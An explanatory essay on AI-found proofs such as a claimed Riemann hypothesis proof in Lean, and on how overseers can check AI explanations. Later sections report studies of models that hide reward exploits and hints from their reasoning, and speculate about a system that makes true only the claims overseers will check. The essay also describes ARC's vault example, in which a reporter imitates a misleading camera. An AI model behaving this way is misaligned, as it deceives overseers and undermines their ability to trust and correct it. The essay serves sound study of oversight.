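The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that every zero of this function has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If so, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. Pagel (2026) points out in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that computers had already confirmed the hypothesis for the first 12 trillion zeros and that almost nobody thought it was false. Mathematicians mainly lacked a reason why it should be true.

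On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the release consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that makes every definition and step explicit enough for a program to check. Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Two days after the release, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end.

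### What the checker guarantees

Lean has a small core program, the kernel, which accepts a proof only if each step obeys Lean's rules of logic. As long as the kernel itself has no faults, any theorem it accepts follows from Lean's axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof. Kernels can have bugs, so volunteers also checked the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with several independently written kernels. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that all of them accepted it. Two of these kernels have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

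People must still check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural-looking Lean version makes this claim about all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

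That slip is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. If the statement required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet its conditions, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

For the Riemann hypothesis, this check was manageable. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had examined it. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement.

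The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes in a Xena Project post that he has met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

A successful check of the code also doesn't show that a written proof published alongside it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the expression is 1. The chatbot returned a correct Lean proof that used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

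Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. One written estimate needs four extra derivatives of a function, while its closest Lean counterpart needs five. They do not claim the written proof is wrong. But Lean's kernel has checked only the code, not the prose where readers look for the explanation.

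### Whether a proof must give insight

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs are valuable because they let mathematicians see why a theorem is true without relying on anyone's word. They accept that human proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians often trust one another in practice, but note that a mathematician can in principle check the argument. They therefore propose that a proof should be shareable, be intelligible and give people insight, a standard they say the Riemann proof does not meet.

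The disagreement is partly about what "proof" means. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of statements, each either an axiom or a logical consequence of earlier ones. The Lean file meets this standard in spirit far better than ordinary published proofs. It seems clearer to call the file a proof and ask separately whether it explains the result.

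An event on the same day shows that a readable proof can be far from certain. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. People could read it, and within hours several of them, using AI models, had reported problems in it.

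One reply to De Toffoli and Duede is that public knowledge has grown whether or not anyone understands the proof. Thousands of published results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis no longer depend on an unproved assumption. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, values mathematics above all for being consistent and for reliably supporting science.

András Juhász had made a related argument a month earlier in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), saying that if AI could find a cure for cancer in weeks, nobody would want researchers to delay it for the sake of their own understanding. The comparison works for a theorem that people can use without knowing why it is true. But Juhász also expects mathematicians to study and generalise the techniques in AI proofs, and is thinking of proofs that people can read, which the Riemann release did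 not include.

Another reply is that people, too, can check a proof first and understand it later. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that as a student he spent many hours on a manuscript by Johan Håstad until every step seemed right. When asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. It came to him years later, while he was writing a different proof with a colleague.

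A clearer proof may never turn up. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a computer that four colours are enough for any map. A simplified proof published in 1997 still needed a computer to check 633 configurations.

*Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) suggests searching for clearer proofs by rewriting and compressing existing ones. A proof becomes shorter when it uses concepts from a shared library or states a repeated argument only once. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein) reports that this version passed all the checks. However, the edition meant to be readable has about 300,000 lines, so its makers evidently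 did not think the shortest version was the clearest.

People have also worked out the proof's overall plan, which *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* lays out in three steps:

- Results from number theory show that certain weighted sums over the primes up to x never rise much above x^0.5, over suitable long ranges of x.
- A zero with a real part above ½ would push such a sum too high. For a real part of 0.6, it would reach the order of x^0.6. So there are no zeros to the right of the line.
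- The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to its left either, apart from the trivial ones.

This is a partial explanation, because it shows how the behaviour of the primes forces the zeros onto the line. The last two steps use well-understood methods. The bound on the sums is the hard part, and the plan gives little idea why it holds. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with AI help, reduces this bound to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but doesn't prove any of them outright.

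In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people had "digested" them, and put the Riemann proof last.

### Simpler proofs within days

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that people can sometimes extract an explanation quickly. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C" has some choice of true and false for its n variables that makes every clause true. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis, proposed in 1999, said that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above 0.

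In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm found by AI whose running time is, apart from less important factors, at most

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. On the website Hexagon, the entry for *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes Anthropic's text as primarily AI-generated and carries the label "Human understanding: some parts".

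Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recommended starting with a proof by Ryan O'Donnell. O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted proofs that aimed for simplicity rather than the best bound. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes Mazor and Pass as saying that the main ideas were their own but that ChatGPT had been invaluable in exploring definitions and approaches.

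A simple description of the method makes the bound easier to understand. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), each level of the recursion squares the number of nodes it handles and reduces the exponent by a constant factor. Squaring a number doubles its logarithm, so six levels starting from 2 reach 2⁶⁴, whose base-2 logarithm is 64. If that factor is √2, six levels divide the exponent by 8, the square root of 64, which would account for the √(log n) in the bound.

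The same paper applies the recursion to a new problem, counting how many choices satisfy exactly j clauses for every j. This refutes another hypothesis about how hard such problems are, although this refutation also follows indirectly from the original ones.

*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) also describes a limit of the method, which appears in network problems where the chosen points must form a connected group. A natural translation of connectedness into a logical formula needs about n log n variables for n points. With that many variables, the exponent in the bound is about n × √(log n) × log log n. This is larger than n, so the algorithm would be slower than trying every choice.

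Many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove somewhat weaker versions of such results from an older hypothesis that the new algorithms do not refute.

This understanding matters more than the algorithm, which has no practical use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound tries every choice on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large.

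This case does not show that mathematicians will understand the Riemann proof as quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic published papers with their refutations, and the central idea was small enough for one person to rewrite in days. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof to take years.

### What would show that an AI's proof explains

A tester can change a condition in the theorem and see whether the same idea gives a matching result, as the pairing does for any evenly spaced list. The recursion for 3-SAT has passed a test of this kind. The Riemann proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. That is encouraging, but one argument has to cover all the cases, because a program could prove each case separately, like someone dividing 16 keypad numbers by 37.

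An explanatory proof should also show which assumptions matter. Deleting an assumption from the Lean code and seeing which steps fail is only a start, since a long proof may use an assumption it doesn't need. A better test uses a case where the assumption and the theorem both fail. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn found such a case in 1936, a function with a symmetry like the zeta function's but with zeros off the line. Unlike the zeta function, it is not a product over the primes. A good explanation of the Riemann hypothesis should identify the step that fails for this function. In the three-step plan, that step is probably the bound on sums over primes, because the argument from symmetry would still work.

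The most demanding test is whether readers can reuse the idea. Bessis describes a theorem that was easy to prove once the right definitions were in place. One of those definitions later helped to solve a well-known problem, and other mathematicians built on the new language. To test an AI's proof this way, researchers could give the proof to one group of mathematicians, tell another group only that the theorem is true, and then give both groups related problems to solve. The second group is necessary because knowing that a theorem is true can itself help people solve related problems. If mathematicians learned that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false, for example, they would know that a faster algorithm exists.

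If people have to rewrite an AI system's proof before anyone can use it, they have done much of the explaining themselves, using material the AI supplied. To test whether the system can explain the proof, researchers should have it write a short account. They should then check that account separately from the code and give it to readers who have seen neither the code nor anyone else's simplification.

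## What overseers could check and trust

Doctors, regulators and a company's own safety staff may have to decide whether to act on an AI system's output. If the system only fits data, they can judge it by its results. If it also gives a correct explanation, they can check more, though much about the system itself may remain unknown.

### Testing results alone

Suppose a hospital has a system that reads patients' records and recommends a drug for inflamed joints without giving reasons. Doctors follow its advice for 300 patients chosen at random and see no serious harm. If the advice harms a share p of patients, the chance of a clean record is

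(1 − p)³⁰⁰

For p = 1 per cent, this is 4.9 per cent. A failure rate of 1 per cent or more would therefore produce such a record less than one time in twenty, so the doctors can put the rate below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same bound. A bound of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million.

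The calculation assumes independent trials and that later patients come from the same source. Suppose the drug is dangerous for people with failing kidneys, who make up 0.5 per cent of the hospital's patients. A random sample of 300 has a 22 per cent chance of including none of them. The doctors would then be right that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, but if the kidney ward adopted the system, its advice would endanger every patient there. The bound also fails if the system can recognise a test and behaves differently in ordinary use.

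Checking a sample of a system's predictions is sometimes enough for overseers to trust it. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) argues that opacity weakens human control only for a narrow set of scientific goals, because scientists can check predictions against their field's standards without knowing how a model works. A hospital whose mix of patients hardly changes could rely on a system in this way if it kept counting failures. Sampling helps much less with rare harms, new kinds of patient and treatments nobody has tried.

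### What a stated explanation adds

Now suppose the system explains its advice as follows: the patient's body makes too much of a signalling protein, which inflames the joint by binding to a receptor there. The drug blocks the receptor, and the kidneys later remove the drug from the blood. The doctors can check each of these claims separately, and each implies a case in which the advice should fail.

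| Claim | Check | Where the advice should fail |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has too much of the protein | Measure it in fluid from the joint | Patients with a normal level |
| The drug blocks the receptor | Add the drug to cells in a laboratory | Patients whose receptor has a different shape |
| The kidneys remove the drug | Measure the drug in blood and urine over time | Patients with failing kidneys, in whom the drug builds up |

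The last row shows the danger that 300 trials could easily have missed. Doctors can also use the explanation to predict the effects of untried actions. If a patient's kidneys remove the drug at half the normal rate, half the usual dose should give about the same average level in the blood. An antibody that removes the protein should also reduce the inflammation. A second drug that blocks the same receptor should add little if the first already blocks nearly all of it. The doctors can test some of these predictions before they rely on the rest.

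An explanation that makes more claims can also be wrong in more ways. If each of the three claims has a 95 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true is only 86 per cent. The explanation may also leave something out, such as damage to the liver. But when a prediction fails, the doctors have some idea which claim to examine first.

A recommendation can be provably correct but address the wrong problem. In *Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough*, Yang (2026) imagines an AI system's plan for public services, with a formally checked proof that no permitted plan costs less. Residents of some districts object that they would wait too long. If people understand which considerations went into the plan, they can add a limit on waiting times and ask how much meeting it would cost. Yang calls this "revisable epistemic control" and notes that it also requires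 time, knowledge and institutions with the authority to respond.

### Opaque models with outside support

Some philosophers think scientists can learn about the world from a model nobody can interpret. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it models.

One of Sullivan's examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which needs only a checkerboard and two kinds of coin. A coin moves if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind, and the board ends up segregated. The model showed how segregation could arise from mild preferences alone. It explained why a real city was segregated only once researchers found evidence that people there had such preferences.

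Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are equally opaque:

- One identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer, so the link is strong, at least for the mostly white skin in the training images.
- Another predicts diseases from medical records. The link is weaker, because the network partly tracks earlier doctors' decisions to order tests.
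- The third guesses sexual orientation from dating photographs. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it told them apart 91 per cent of the time. Its builders saw this as support for a theory about hormones in the womb, but the network also picked up grooming and photographic habits, which hormones in the womb do not explain.

These cases show that outside evidence matters, but knowing how the network works may also matter. Everyone who uses Schelling's model knows its rule, but nobody can state the rule that a large trained network follows, so it is harder to know what evidence to look for with the network.

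Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, replies that Sullivan overstates how much such models explain. Jensen thinks scientists do not know the causal mechanism behind the dependencies the model has found. For example, the melanoma network's link to real cancers is well supported, but the network does not explain why a cell becomes cancerous.

Oh and Jin are stricter still, arguing that even a faithful description of an accurate network needs outside support before it counts as a serious hypothesis about the world. McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, applies the same concern to explanations that language models write, because incompatible mechanisms can fit the same observations, as with the lever and the pump.

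In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) avoids much of this dispute by separating how scientists find an idea from how they justify it. In one case, mathematicians trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots, the signature, from their geometry. The network was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so a connection probably existed. The mathematicians formed a conjecture from the three geometric quantities that contributed most to the predictions. After finding counterexamples, they revised the conjecture and gave a proof that does not depend on the network.

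The other case is about predicting where aftershocks will occur. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the existing theory scored 0.583 and a neural network scored 0.85. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo later matched the network's score using a formula with only two fitted parameters, so the deep network may have been unnecessary. But Duede's point still holds, because the case for a theory of aftershocks rests on physics and on how well the theory itself predicts.

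A hospital could use an opaque system in the same way, letting it suggest drugs and then testing them in clinical trials. But a doctor who must treat a patient today needs a justification for the recommendation itself, and Duede accepts that opacity is a problem in that case. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, likewise argues that greater risks call for stronger outside validation and more transparency. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) also judges opacity by the scientific method around a model, since that method can make the problem better or worse.

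### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The system's account of the drug may be correct even if the system recommended it for another reason, such as a manufacturer's name in the patient's file. The doctors could remove the name and see whether the recommendation changes, much as researchers alter data to measure evidence-grounded accuracy. It would be easier if they could read the system's reasons.

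Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether this text names what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so overseers can't take length as a sign that reasoning is faithful.

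Training that rewarded correct answers improved these rates only modestly before the gains levelled off. The researchers also trained models in settings where an exploit earned rewards without a correct answer. The models learned to use the exploit but in most settings mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available parameters, using hints that all pointed to wrong answers. In the 10,276 cases where a text hint seemed to change the answer, the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also varied with the type of hint.

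| Source of the hinted answer | Share of cases acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The answer that grading software expects | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% |

The models therefore mentioned hints most often when the hints involved breaking rules. This is mildly reassuring for overseers who read reasoning to detect misconduct, but the models that Anthropic trained to use an exploit rarely mentioned it.

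The rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient and the model may have changed. Judging the same cases by a second method raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent, and the rate for one model from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent. Young also ran each version of a question only once, so some switches to the hinted answer may have happened by chance.

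Overseers who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so the omission need not be concealment.

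*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that these tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. Any short text must omit most of what a network computes. In some models, more than half of the texts marked unfaithful were faithful by other tests. Allowing models to generate more text also made them mention hints more often, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings. The objection is a good reason not to call every omission a lie. But if the manufacturer's name decided the recommendation, the doctors need to know that, and an account that omits it is as bad for them as a false one.

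Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models gave plausible arguments for answering yes to both. The rate of unfaithful reasoning was as high as 13 per cent for one model, but 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. A model can be consistent about X and Y and still omit what influenced it, so these low figures don't contradict the hint studies. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* still described the science of AI reasoning as "far from settled".

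Pres and colleagues propose training models so that their self-descriptions match their behaviour. If a model says it would refuse one request but not another, training would compare that statement with what the model does. Training could fix a mismatch by changing either the description or the behaviour, but a faithful self-explanation requires changing the description. They also cite an experiment in which training for consistency made models more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

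### Whether science needs faithful reports

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that scientific explanations are meant to let other researchers evaluate a claim, find where they disagree and build on it. In their view, explanations were never supposed to be faithful reports of anyone's thinking, and human scientists cannot reliably observe their own reasoning either. They propose that several different AI models should debate a recommendation, and that the record of the debate can serve as the explanation for the recommendation.

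This is convincing for claims about the world, which the doctors can test wherever they come from. But overseers also want to predict what the system will do with the next patient, and they may never learn from the debate that a manufacturer's name affects its choices. The same problem arises with people, which is one reason hospitals require doctors to declare payments from drug companies rather than relying on the reasons they give for a prescription.

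### Explanations that persuade too well

People do not always use an explanation to check advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer questions from a law-school admission test. Participants received recommendations from an AI system about as accurate as they were, and in some conditions the recommendations came with explanations. The recommendations improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve results further, but it made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

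Mark Steyvers and colleagues found a similar effect with language models in 2025. Longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Overseers could reduce the problem by writing down their own judgement before reading the explanation, or by asking someone who has not seen how the system presents its claims to judge them.

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett (2024) describe a wider danger in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. Scientists who rely on AI may think they understand a subject better than they do, and may believe they are considering every plausible hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit AI tools. Messeri and Crockett base this argument on research into how people think and how scientific communities work. They did not run a trial of AI in laboratories,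 so the size of the effect remains unknown.

Singer and Garzino Demo reply that groups of differently built models would keep more hypotheses under consideration. They add that asking one model to criticise itself is not enough, because its criticisms will generally have the same gaps as its first answer. Several models trained on similar text could also share gaps.

A system that explains well may also be able to mislead well, because both are easier if it can predict what a reader will conclude. A weak system's false explanations tend to contain obvious mistakes, but a strong system's may agree with everything its overseers already know. Passing the tests of explanation could therefore be a reason for more scrutiny, even though a good explainer won't necessarily deceive.

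Suppose a recommendation rests on 20 claims, one of them false, and the doctors have time to check five. If they choose at random after receiving the explanation, they have a 25 per cent chance of finding the false one. If the system can predict which five they will check, it can make sure that all five are true. The doctors should also check any claim that would change the decision if it were false. These checks don't reveal facts that the system has left out, so the doctors need another source to look for omissions.

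### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system whose main job is to explain. This "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own in the world. One part would generate theories that account for observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop this kind of AI.

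One intended use is as a guardrail that blocks another system's dangerous actions. It would average over the theories instead of trusting only the likeliest one:

P(harm) = sum over theories of P(theory given the data) × P(harm if the theory is true)

Suppose the evidence leaves two theories about how the body removes the joint drug. There is an 80 per cent chance that the liver removes it, in which case a patient with failing kidneys has a 1 per cent risk of harm. There is a 20 per cent chance that the kidneys remove it, in which case the risk is 50 per cent. The average risk, weighted by those chances, is 10.8 per cent. If the hospital's limit is 5 per cent, the guardrail blocks the recommendation, whereas a system that used only the more likely theory would calculate a risk of 1 per cent and allow it.

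The proposal depends on the difference between fitting and explaining, because a guardrail must evaluate actions that nobody has tried. But no computer can list every possible theory, so the system must approximate the weighted average over theories, and its errors may be largest in unfamiliar cases. If it gives the true theory almost no weight, its predictions will be wrong with high confidence.

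A system without goals can also become part of one that has them. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to achieve an aim and have a program carry out the answers. The design therefore needs controls on how people use the system. Overseers would also have to know what the system's theories mean. If it invents its own concepts, a variable that seems to stand for a patient's health might instead stand for what the medical records will show.

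### Eliciting latent knowledge

The non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) described this last difficulty in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The overseers train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

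The reporter might learn to translate what the predictor has computed about the vault, or it might learn to give the answer that a person watching the camera would give.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Answer from a translator | Answer from an imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | The diamond | Still there | Still there |
| A thief takes it | An empty stand | Gone | Gone |
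| A thief takes it and puts a photograph in front of the camera | The diamond | Gone | Still there |

People can label the first two cases correctly, and both reporters get them right. They would label the third case wrongly if they saw only the camera's picture, so training on that label would favour the imitator. A drug that improves a blood test without helping the patient would be the medical equivalent of the photograph.

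ARC's researchers looked for a training method that would always produce the translator. For each proposal, they tried to imagine a network on which it would fail. For example, training could favour the simpler reporter, but if the predictor's concepts are very different from ours, translating them may be more complicated than imitating a person. Requiring consistent answers also fails, because an imitator can consistently report the false belief that the diamond is safe. ARC found no method that worked in every such case.

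One objection is that this standard is too strict, because a method that works on the networks people actually build would be valuable even if someone can imagine a network on which it fails. Another is that the predictor may not contain the knowledge, just as the networks that predicted orbits may not have used anything like Newton's law. The predictor might forecast the camera's picture without representing the diamond, and then no reporter could extract the answer from it.

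Researchers can test a reporter by staging cases in which they know the truth but the camera image is misleading. For example, they could hide the diamond, put a photograph of it in front of the camera and ask the reporter where the diamond is. If the reporter answers correctly without having trained on such cases, that is evidence that it is the translator, but only for the kinds of tampering that people have thought to stage.
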